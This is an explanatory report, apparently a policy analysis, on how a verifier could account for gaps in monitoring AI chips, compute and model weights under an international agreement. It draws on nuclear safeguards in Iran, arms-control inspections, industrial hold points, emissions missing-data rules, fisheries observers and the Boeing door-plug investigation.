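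False alarms complicate deterrence because they hurt both the inspector and the operator. If the operator always obeyed, testing would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would do better to stop, which would give the operator a reason to cheat. Avenhaus finds that the inspector can avoid this problem by making a credible public commitment to keep testing. The inspector also chooses how sensitive the test should be. A more sensitive test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, and the best choice is just sensitive enough to make cheating unattractive. Deterrence therefore requires honest operators to accept some false alarms.

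Some officials and political scientists object to models that assume a state may break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing that inspections deter cheating requires working out what the state would gain from it. This is fair, but the verifier still has to estimate the operator's gain and penalty, and an error in either can make monthly inspections look sufficient when only daily ones would deter cheating.

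The comparison with AI fails most clearly in another of Avenhaus's models, which concerns a nuclear or chemical plant that inspectors visit during the year. In the model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any earlier violation, so the visits before it only reveal the violation sooner. That assumption is reasonable for an inventory of chips, because a missing chip will still be missing in December. It does not hold for model weights, because a thorough inspection of the original file can't reveal that someone copied it in March.

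### What to do after a gap

A verifier who discovers a gap has to work out when it began and ended. The window runs from the last observation the verifier still trusts to the first one after the fault, so it may be much longer than the fault itself. If a camera stopped on Saturday, but someone could have altered its recordings at any time since inspectors checked the seal on Monday, the window begins on Monday.

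The verifier can then calculate the ceiling, leaving out any chip time that other evidence accounts for. In the 72-hour example, an independent electricity meter might show that the chips were idle for 48 hours, which would reduce the ceiling at 40% utilisation from 1.04 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Declared training can also reduce the amount of compute left unexplained. Suppose the operator gives the verifier a hash of a model snapshot just before the gap and presents a later snapshot from the same run just after it. Re-execution confirms the training between the two, which required 9 × 10^24 FLOP. About 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP then remains unexplained at 40% utilisation, or 4.0 × 10^24 if the operator could have reached 50%. The subtraction is valid only if the declared training ran on these chips. An operator with a hidden cluster could do that training there and use the known chips for something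 else.

Logs written during the gap are weaker evidence than hashes handed over beforehand, but the verifier should still collect them. To go undetected, a false log has to agree with the snapshots, the electricity bill, the cloud provider's records and what staff remember. The agreement also has to specify how long operators keep these records. If operators may delete logs after 30 days, the logs may already be gone when an inspector discovers the gap on day 40.

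Finally, the verifier takes a new baseline by repeating the full count that Scher and Thiergart propose for the start of monitoring. Inspectors compare every serial number with the earlier list, test whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering, replace the seals and record hashes of the models on site. Nuclear inspectors also re-measure material after losing what they call continuity of knowledge.

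### What a new baseline cannot restore

A new baseline can make the chip inventory fully reliable again from the day it is taken, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. If all 100,000 serial numbers are present and the chips are genuine, none is missing. Some chips may have left during the gap and returned, but the ceiling on compute already allows for this if it assumes that every chip ran at full speed throughout the gap, wherever it was.

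The verifier can recover only part of the record of what the chips computed. Logs, meters and reruns may account for most of the window, and the verifier can carry the rest forward as unexplained compute. This amount grows only if there is another gap, and the parties can agree in advance how much they will tolerate.

For weights, the new baseline can't show whether anyone copied them during the unobserved period. Copying leaves the original files unchanged, and a fast link can send a one-terabyte model more than 3,000 times in 72 hours. Further inspections of those sites, however thorough, can't reduce this uncertainty. A copy found elsewhere could prove that a transfer took place, but the verifier can't assume that no copy exists just because none has been found.

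The doubt applies only to models that existed during the gap. The verifier can vouch for the whole history of any model that the operator later trains from random weights under unbroken observation. If the operator instead continues training an old model, anyone who copied it during the gap has only the earlier version, although they could train it further themselves.

A physical limit on outgoing traffic can also cap how much data could have left over the network unobserved, provided that the limit keeps working when the monitoring fails. At 100 kilobytes per second, at most 26 gigabytes could leave in 72 hours, less than 3% of a one-terabyte file. The verifier would need to add up these amounts across successive gaps, as it does with chip-hours, and allow for compression. The limit would not stop anyone from removing a storage drive by hand.

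A verifier that can afford only a few backup sensors and guards should therefore put them at the exits, covering both the network cables and the doors. If a power meter is out for three days, the verifier can still calculate how much compute the gap allows and perhaps account for it. But if outgoing traffic on a fast link goes unrecorded for even two minutes, later inspections of the site may be unable to establish whether the weights were copied out.

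## How nuclear, missile and chemical inspections handled lost observation

Arms inspectors have dealt with unobserved periods for more than sixty years, and nuclear inspectors have the most detailed rules for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments use their uranium and plutonium only for permitted purposes. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Seals and cameras therefore have to cover most of the year at a typical site.

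### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA decides how closely to watch a site based partly on how much material a bomb would take and how quickly someone could turn that material into bomb parts. Its safeguards glossary calls the first a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope bomb makers need) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235.

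The second number is the conversion time. It is based on the assumption that the workshops already exist and their staff have practised with dummy parts, and it excludes transporting the material and assembling the weapon. An earlier edition of the IAEA glossary sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, meaning how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

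| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

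The shortest conversion time is well below the shortest detection goal. A government with plutonium metal and a rehearsed workshop could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before a monthly inspection revealed the loss. Once the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material, the goals no longer apply in full there, and the agency can inspect some sites less intensively.

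Some critics consider the quantities too large. A paper from NPEC, an American research group on nuclear proliferation, repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. It also points out that 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20% contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity under the rule for less enriched material. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for three significant quantities.

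Even the existing goals are hard to meet. In 2000, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of the 276 facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium and partly met them at another 7%, according to the American think tank FDD (2017). A missed goal means that inspectors could not verify the material in time, not that any was missing.

### Accounts, seals and cameras

Nuclear inspection starts from bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator keeps a running total and then compares it with what is physically there:

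Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Accounts of countable objects, such as fuel assemblies, should balance exactly. Accounts of powders, liquids and gases almost never do, because every measurement has an error and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and the combined error is 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Errors in utilisation cause the same problem in compute accounting.

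Measuring everything at every visit would be slow and expensive, so inspectors measure once and try to preserve the result, which they call continuity of knowledge. As long as a seal shows that nobody has opened a container, the last measurement of its contents still holds. The limits on inspection effort show how much work this can save. At most larger facilities, the IAEA may use only a set number of person-days a year. The limit is 50 at a reactor or a sealed store and at least 450 at a plant that processes plutonium.

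A seal can reveal that someone has been in, but it cannot keep them out. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the fastening, because someone could cut through the wall and leave the seal intact. Simple seals carry unique markings that inspectors check on site or at headquarters. Electronic seals monitor a loop, often of optical fibre, and log each time it opens. Cameras and other unattended instruments authenticate their recordings, and regular reports on the equipment's condition can warn the IAEA of a fault before it causes a long gap in observation.

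Canadian-designed CANDU reactors refuel while running, and inspectors can't reach the fuel until it arrives in a storage pool, so engineers need to plan for monitoring instruments from the start. Whitlock describes how engineers, beginning in the late 1970s, developed radiation monitors and fuel counters that became part of the standard reactor design. This is a useful precedent for building monitoring into AI chips or data centres, although detecting radiation is much simpler than recognising a computation.

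When a seal breaks or a camera fails, IAEA inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any is missing. They do not treat the failure itself as proof of theft. Where another measurement would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures instead of one. The second measure helps only if it can withstand whatever disabled the first. Two cameras on the same power supply could fail together, but a camera and a seal probably would not.

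### Moving spent fuel into dry storage

Spent reactor fuel usually spends years under water, where inspectors can check it fairly easily. Its radiation makes the water glow blue, and a viewing device above the pool can distinguish real fuel from other objects. Operators later move much of the fuel into heavy, closed containers for dry storage. After that the glow is no longer visible, and reopening a container is expensive and hazardous. The inspectors' tools suggest how to get through such a move without losing the record:

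1. Before loading, inspectors check the fuel in the pool. One type of scanner can detect a single missing fuel pin.
2. During loading, an inspector or a camera watches the operation, so that nobody can replace a verified assembly with a dummy.
3. Radiation monitors at the exit confirm that irradiated fuel passed through.
4. Inspectors apply two independent measures to the closed container, such as two different kinds of seal.
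5. They may also seal the container to a fixed object, so that they don't have to lift it later to examine its underside.

The risk is greatest during the few hours between the last check in the pool and the closing of the seals. If one seal fails five years later, the other may still preserve the record, but inspectors need to know about a camera failure during loading before the lid goes on, while they can still check the fuel. The operator therefore has to wait for the inspectors, much as civilian industries stop work at a hold point.

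With model weights there is no pool to go back to, so the recording equipment would have to be working before training begins.

### Arriving at short notice

Seals suit material that stays in one place, but in a working enrichment plant, uranium gas flows through halls of centrifuges. The operator might enrich uranium beyond the declared level, and inspectors who studied the halls closely could learn how to build the centrifuges. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA handles both problems with "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors can enter the halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals, under arrangements that protect the centrifuge design. How often they visit depends on the plant.

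Enrichment can leave particles on surfaces, so the samples may contain traces of a forbidden run that ended before inspectors arrived. AI training leaves no comparable residue, which is why Shavit wanted chips to store hashes of their work.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, though it can make some routine visits without notice. If a country has an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. An AI developer could easily stop a training job or copy a file in that time, though a country could not dismantle a centrifuge hall.

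At factories that make reactor fuel, the operator sends production data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice to compare the entries with the material on site. The operator has to file each entry without knowing whether anyone will check it, so a limited number of visits can cover every transfer within the country. Re-execution of AI training relies on the same principle.

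Random visits also make it harder for an operator to cheat by "borrowing" material from another site for inspectors to count. The IAEA may also inspect several sites simultaneously so that the same material can't be counted twice. An AI verifier would need both methods if an operator could truck identical servers between data centres.

### How inspectors lost the record in Iran

In Iran, the IAEA lost different parts of its record at different times. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had accepted more inspection than its basic safeguards agreement requires, but it stopped doing so on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since that month. They also lost the wider access that an additional protocol gives, and Iran stopped supplying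 early designs of new facilities.

A deal of 12 September 2021 was meant to repair some of the damage. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi had already warned that his confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge was declining and had recently fallen much further, according to Crisis Group. In November, he complained that Iran was still refusing access to a workshop at Karaj, which prevented the agency from fully restoring its surveillance, according to The Jerusalem Post. In June 2022, Iran removed surveillance cameras that it had accepted under the 2015 deal.

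Before June 2025, inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium. They were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 13 June, Israel began attacking nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, a law suspended Iran's cooperation with the IAEA.

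The record of Iran's nuclear material quickly became unreliable once the attacks began. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency had received no accounting reports from Iran since that day. On 30 July, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that the check was overdue.

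Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November. By then, the Associated Press (2025) reported, the IAEA had told its member states that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the attacked sites. In early February 2026, the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the complex had suffered illegal attacks. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

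In September, the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The UK government (2026) told the board that Iran had allowed no field inspections in the preceding reporting period. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant from 12 to 15 September, but the IAEA's 13 November report still had no information on the status of any other declared facility. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let inspectors return to the bombed sites, Murphy (2026) reported.

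Bomb damage explains only part of this. The IAEA has confirmed that the June 2025 attacks did not affect 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities.

### What the IAEA can no longer establish

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg. If all 440.9 kg is at 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check this material for 17 months, although the goal is to check it every month. The IAEA can't tell how much uranium Iran now has, what form it is in or where it is. It also can't tell how many centrifuges Iran has or whether enrichment has stopped.

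Grossi concludes that the IAEA cannot rule out the possibility that Iran has taken some of the uranium for weapons, but he does not claim that it has. An inspectorate should treat a gap in observation this way, because it lacks the evidence either to accuse the state or to clear it.

The IAEA's requests show what a new baseline would require. In August 2025, it asked Iran for special reports on the high- and low-enriched uranium at the attacked sites, along with updated design information. Inspectors would then visit to compare the buildings with the designs and verify the material. In February 2026, the IAEA asked to do both at the Isfahan tunnels. Iran had offered much less. Under its proposal, the IAEA would apply case by case to visit undamaged sites, and the two sides would negotiate access to the damaged ones only after Iran had reported on them.

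Full access would restore some parts of the record better than others:

| What inspectors lost sight of | When regular access ended | What a new count could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared enriched uranium | June 2025 | How much is present now | What happened to any shortfall |
| Centrifuge production | February 2021 | How many machines Iran presents | How many others it made |
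| The enrichment plant at Isfahan | Inspectors never had access | What the plant contains now | What it contained earlier |

If inspectors found 400 kg of the most highly enriched uranium, they would know that most of it had not left, but the missing 40.9 kg could contain almost one significant quantity. The new measurement alone would not show whether the missing material was under rubble, the bombing had scattered it, or someone had taken it.

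The centrifuges are harder to account for because inspectors have no complete earlier total to compare with a new count. They could estimate the most that the known workshops could have produced since 2021, much as an AI verifier can calculate the most computation that chips could have done during a gap. That estimate would not include production at an unknown workshop.

Inspectors have no baseline for the Isfahan enrichment plant. Iran declared it in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the attacks began. According to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. This is worrying because, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), it was Iran's only enrichment plant not destroyed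 or badly damaged in the June 2025 campaign.

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that both campaigns followed IAEA findings. Iran also fears that an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, but in May 2025 inspectors had mistakenly taken pages describing the interior of the Fordow enrichment plant to Vienna. The IAEA returned them and denied any breach of confidentiality, but Iran withdrew its approval of the two inspectors.

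In the IAEA's view, none of this entitles Iran to suspend its obligations. A state could still raise the same objection to an AI treaty, because a verified list of data centres and the chips inside them would also be a list of targets. Secrecy would protect the list only from people outside the inspectorate. Grossi now proposes that Iran take gradual steps towards normal inspections. Partial access would be better than none, but each month of delay in reaching the uranium lengthens the period inspectors must account for.

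### Staying at the gate

Some agreements have tried to avoid gaps in observation by keeping inspectors on site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The inspectors watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

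The inspectors at the factory gate didn't need to know everything that happened inside, because a missile is too large to take out unnoticed. The same method could work for racks of AI servers leaving a factory or data centre, but it would do little to stop anyone from copying model weights. Inspectors also have to be at the gate all the time. If a missile left during an unwatched night, it could be far away by morning, and a later search of the factory would not reveal that it had gone.

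Chemical-weapons inspectors stay on site while a destruction plant is operating. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban, can do this with a fairly small staff because the work at each plant eventually ends. Once inspectors have seen a batch of nerve agent destroyed, later gaps in observation don't matter for that batch because it can't be recovered. However, they can't learn from watching the plant whether a government has undeclared stocks. Watching a copy of an AI model being deleted gives less assurance, because the model could be restored from another copy.

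New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on visiting inspectors instead of permanent ones. The two governments suspended the visits in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Satellites could still observe missile silos and submarines, but they couldn't count the warheads inside a missile. An agreement on AI should therefore specify what replaces visits during an emergency and when they must resume, instead of leaving the restart to a new negotiation.

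### Ninety-nine mechanisms in 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries let the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international body in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

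These institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival government. The rules protecting satellite surveillance, ten clauses against interference and seven bans on concealment, were all in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty among many countries should protect national monitoring too.

One proposal would create an international body for AI that continuously monitors power use, chip exports and cloud services, and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

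The data support the case for an international inspectorate, but they cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not which mechanisms caught violations or survived a political crisis. Iran shows the risk of relying on continuous monitoring, since a host government can remove cameras. It also shows that an automatic trigger for inspections does not guarantee access. The IAEA noticed the traffic at Isfahan in its own satellite analysis and asked for an inspection without waiting for another government to make an accusation, but it had no way to get into the tunnels.

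### Chips, computation and copies

Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three weaknesses in the comparison between AI and earlier arms control. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. AI companies may pay senior engineers $500,000 to $3 million a year, while international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, much faster than chemical weapons do.

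All three are serious, though the first applies less to nuclear inspections than to chemical ones, because enriched uranium also has both civilian and military uses. They don't cover a more basic difference, which is that a model can be in two places at once, unlike a missile or a kilogram of plutonium.

Nuclear inspection methods suit chips well, because inspectors can seal and recount chips like fuel assemblies. The computation chips perform is more like the powder and liquid in a processing plant, where measured amounts never exactly match the records.

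The IAEA's way of setting timeliness goals would also work for computation. Suppose a treaty set its significant quantity at 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a site with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples would need about three days to do that much computation, one with 10,000 about a month, and one with 1,000 more than nine months. Except at the largest sites, these times are comparable to the nuclear conversion times. A verifier could check the smallest sites every few months but would have to check the largest at least every day or two. The verifier would also have to shorten these intervals whenever an operator installed more or faster chips, and whenever better algorithms led the parties to lower the limit. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not keep falling.

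Model weights have no workable timeliness goal of this kind, because one complete copy is a significant quantity and can leave within minutes. A verifier also cannot resolve a broken seal by measuring the weights again, the way nuclear inspectors re-measure material. The most relevant IAEA practice is therefore the one for material that is hard to re-measure. A verifier would want two independent systems at every exit, each able to keep recording if the other failed.

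## Industrial rules for steps that must be witnessed or recorded

Nuclear inspectors can often go back to a container and measure its contents again. Many industrial steps leave much less to measure afterward, because the steel is under concrete or the smoke has left the chimney. Regulators therefore decide in advance what happens if nobody was watching. They may stop the work, assume that the operator performed badly during the gap, require an independent witness, or make the operator keep a recording.

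### Work that waits for an inspector

At a hold point, work stops until an authorised person has inspected or witnessed a step and agreed that work can continue. American nuclear builders must follow Criterion X of Appendix B in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the online text of the federal rules for reactors. The criterion does not list the steps that need a hold, but it requires the company to mark any mandatory hold in its work documents, so the crew knows about it before the job starts.

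The person who releases the hold represents the company, not the government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a parallel rule for spent-fuel storage, which requires the consent of the licensee's or certificate holder's "designated representative" before work continues. The inspector cannot be the person who did the work but may be a colleague.

Criterion X does not specify what happens if a crew works through a hold, but other parts of Appendix B require the company to identify and correct departures from its requirements. How easily it can do so depends on the step. An inspector who was absent for a weld can usually still examine it, while one who was absent when steel bars were encased in a concrete wall may have to order part of the wall broken open. If direct inspection is impossible, the NRC's storage rule requires the company to monitor the methods, equipment and staff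 instead. If neither is adequate alone, it requires both.

These rules may loosen. In 2026 the NRC proposed letting licensees choose updated quality-assurance standards, and the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes a proposed appendix of streamlined criteria.

An AI agreement could adopt hold points for steps that an operator already has to declare, such as starting a large training run, resuming a paused one or sending weights to a new holder. Under this rule, OpenAI would have needed an outsider's signature before its restart on 1 October 2026, and the outsider could have recorded a hash of the saved model and a list of the chips assigned to it.

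If 100,000 chips stand idle for a day waiting for an inspector, the operator loses 2.4 million chip-hours, so an agreement would need a deadline for the inspector and should let the chips do other declared work in the meantime. It would also have to settle whether training may go ahead if the inspector misses the deadline. If it may, an operator could gain by delaying the inspector's visa, but if it may not, a rival state could hold up a competitor by sending nobody. Industrial inspection plans often use a weaker "witness point" for less critical steps, where the inspector receives notice but the crew may continue if no one comes. An agreement could let an AI operator continue on the same terms if it first handed over the hashes that a later check would need.

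A domestic regulator worried about carelessness may accept a company representative's signature, but a rival state would want its own representative to sign. Neither arrangement would stop an employee from copying weights without declaring it.

### Missing hours count against the operator

Many American power stations continuously measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys and must surrender an emission allowance for each ton they release. When a monitor fails, the plant still needs a value for every missing hour. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR, 40 CFR Part 75) prescribes the substitute value, which depends on the length of the outage and on the monitor's availability, roughly the share of the plant's operating hours with valid readings.

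Suppose the sulphur dioxide readings in the hours just before and after an outage average 400 parts per million. Over the previous 720 hours of valid data, about 30 days of continuous running, 10% of readings were above 520, 5% were above 560, and the highest was 700. The plant's "maximum potential concentration", a ceiling calculated in advance from evidence such as the sulphur in its fuel, is 1,200. The plant would then have to report these values for every missing hour:

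| Monitor availability | Six-hour outage | Thirty-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 (average of the hours before and after) | 520 (90th percentile) |
| 90% to just under 95% | 400 (average of the hours before and after) | 560 (95th percentile) |
| 80% to just under 90% | 700 (highest recent reading) | 700 (highest recent reading) |
| Below 80% | 1,200 (maximum potential) | 1,200 (maximum potential) |

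The milder values for short outages apply for up to 24 hours in the top band but only 8 hours in the next. If the plant emitted one ton an hour throughout the 30-hour outage and the flow of gas stayed constant, it released 30 tons but would have to report 39 tons with the best monitoring record and 90 with the worst.

The rule makes this plant pay for more pollution than it probably caused, and a poor record makes each later outage more expensive. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone broke the monitor on purpose. If they counted missing hours as zero emissions instead, the plant could save 30 allowances by unplugging its monitor. The plant can avoid substitute data altogether by running a backup monitor, which must generally be certified before the gap begins (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

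The rule leaves some incentive to cheat during short outages. A plant with a good record could burn dirtier coal in the middle of a 20-hour outage and report the average of two clean hours. It couldn't do this often, because every missing hour lowers its availability. For a plant that runs all year, 5% is 438 hours, or about 18 days.

A verifier of AI chips could also automatically count missing hours against the operator, but should not use the same mild substitute values. Suppose that declared jobs left 2% of the usual work of a 100,000-chip cluster unexplained in the hours before and after the 72-hour gap. Filling the gap with that average would add 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP to the operator's unexplained total. Assuming that every chip ran undeclared work at full speed would add 2.6 × 10^25, about 125 times as much. Sulphur readings in the example can at most triple, while a cluster can go from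 almost no undeclared work to only undeclared work within minutes. A single undeclared run can also break a treaty, whereas the damage from sulphur builds up over the year.

An AI verifier should therefore count all missing time, from the first hour, as if the chips had run at full speed, then subtract whatever other evidence accounts for. An availability score could still determine how the verifier responds. A site with 99% coverage might only have the missing chip-hours added to its running total, while one with 85% might also have to accept a new inventory and a second set of sensors.

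Under Part 75, the worst-case substitute is also sometimes a low value. When plants use oxygen readings to calculate how much fuel they burned, they must substitute low values for missing readings, because less leftover oxygen implies more burning. An AI verifier filling a gap should likewise assume a low figure for how much declared work was completed, unless reruns confirm more.

Values substituted for missing data can't show whether anyone copied model weights during a gap. But a treaty could charge the operator for every unrecorded minute at an exit, which would give the operator a reason to keep the recorder working.

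### A witness on the receiving ship

Tuna boats can stay at sea for months if carrier ships collect their catch, a practice called transhipment. It also lets crews mix illegal fish with legal fish far from any port inspector. ICCAT (2025), the commission that manages Atlantic tuna, bans transfers at sea except from large longline vessels, which fish with long lines of baited hooks. Any carrier that receives fish from them must have an observer on board, placed by the commission's secretariat.

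IMCS Network's *Strengthening Transshipment in Tuna RFMOs* (2019), a review of the rules by an international network of fisheries enforcement officials, found that the five tuna commissions generally required 100% observer coverage of carrier vessels. A separate body for the south-east Atlantic had banned transhipment at sea entirely. The *ICCAT regional observer programme for transhipment at sea*, as written into British law, requires the observer to compare the quantity transferred with both the transhipment declaration and the fishing vessel's logbook. Vessels may not start or continue a transfer without an observer, except in an emergency that they report, so the transfer is normally a hold point.

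According to MRAG's *IOTC transhipment regional observer programme*, two private contractors, MRAG and Capfish, select, train and place the observers in the Indian Ocean, so neither ship chooses its observer. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) approves the training, each recruitment and deployment, and the observers' reports. On board, observers check the fishing vessel's identity and make their own estimate of the weight, number and species of the fish. The IOTC publishes a yearly summary from the contractor that compares observed with declared weights (IOTC, 2026).

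Observers on carriers see the fish arrive but not how it was caught, and the Indian Ocean programme applies only to large longliners and the carriers that serve them. IOTC also exempts transfers between Maldivian pole-and-line boats and their collector vessels from its usual data reporting, though they must meet other conditions. Observers may also be in danger. Keith Davis, an experienced American observer, disappeared from the carrier *Victoria 168* in the Pacific in September 2015, and nobody has established what happened to him. An observer alone on a ship for weeks depends on the crew for food, safety and communications while checking that crew's work.

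Independent witnesses are also expensive, and some governments would prefer to use their own people. The commission for southern bluefin tuna let Indonesia try using its own for two years on specified wooden carriers that fly its flag. According to CCSBT's *Report Back on ID Transhipment Trial* (2025), the trial had a fixed end date of 31 October 2025 and an independent review of its performance. AI regulators who want to let companies provide their own witnesses could start with similar terms.

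Authorised transfers of model weights are similar enough that a verifier could copy three features of these programmes. The witness should cover every declared transfer, because a sample would miss most of them. An outside body should choose the witness, so that neither the sender nor the recipient can pick a friendly one. The witness should be stationed with the recipient when one recipient serves many senders. A cloud provider that receives models from five developers would need one team at its receiving site instead of five at the developers' offices. That team could compare the hash of the arriving file with the declared hash, which is far more exact than estimating the weight of frozen tuna.

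Undeclared transfers of fish between ships are easier to detect than secret transfers of model weights, because the ships have to meet in the open and stay together while cranes move tons of fish. Satellites can sometimes detect the meeting even when no observer is aboard.

### A door plug that nobody recorded opening

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), that the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

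Boeing staff had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's mechanics could replace five damaged rivets next to it. Opening it undid work that inspectors had already accepted, so Boeing's procedures required a "removal record". The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps for putting everything back and required a new inspection, but nobody created one. The most experienced member of the door team was on leave, and none of the on-duty workers interviewed had opened such a plug before.

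Investigators reconstructed the missing history from messages, photographs, timecards and badge logs. The plug was open by 10:53 on 18 September and still open at 17:09 the next day. A photograph sent at about 18:39 that evening shows it closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Someone therefore closed it during those roughly 90 minutes, when no one from the door team was on shift. None of the staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened or closed it.

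Boeing kept its production records for the life of the aircraft plus ten years, but none of them documented the plug's removal. Security video might have shown it, but Boeing kept video for only 30 days, and the accident happened 108 days after the plug was closed.

The remaining paperwork also looked complete. On 20 September, a quality inspector gave the final approval for the job that included the rivet repair. She later explained that she had checked that every listed step had a signature and had not looked at the aircraft. By then the cabin wall panels covered the plug. The computer system could stop a job with an unfinished removal record, but it could not detect that no one had created a required record.

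Boeing later found 62 documented cases since 2018 of workers opening or removing such plugs during production, on 28 aircraft, all with the proper records. A search of records misses any case that nobody recorded, and a custody log for model weights has the same weakness.

Boeing simplified the removal instructions and let only specially trained staff create removal records. Workers must now complete certain tasks before an aircraft moves to the next factory position, unless managers assess the risk and agree on a plan. Boeing and its supplier also designed extra catches that hold the plug even without the bolts. The wall panels won't fit unless the catches are engaged, so the next worker would notice if they weren't. Lanyards keep removed bolts hanging in sight. In May 2025, Boeing expected to fit this design to new aircraft in 2026, after certification.

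For AI, the most useful part of the Boeing case is the redesigned panel, because it does not rely on anyone remembering to fill in a form. The ledger checks that Rinberg and colleagues suggest could work similarly if servers refused to load any model without an entry. At sites that use the ledger, this would catch most cases where an engineer moved a model and forgot to record it. It would not catch a thief, who could load the weights on ordinary servers elsewhere, whereas a Boeing fuselage has to continue down the same production line.

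### A recording that lasted two hours

The same accident also left a gap in the cockpit audio. The aircraft's voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. Alaska Airlines instructed pilots in its manual to cut the recorder's power after an accident if possible, but the pilots did not, and the recording of the flight had been overwritten by the time maintenance staff reached the switch. Investigators could still reconstruct the flight from the data recorder and interviews, but they could not determine whether anything besides noise had stopped the pilots and cabin crew from hearing one another.

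The NTSB listed more than 20 of its investigations since October 2018 that had been hampered by overwritten cockpit voice recordings. It had asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an airliner nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco in 2017 and the recording was overwritten before the airline understood how serious the incident was. International standards already called for 25 hours on large commercial aircraft built from 2021.

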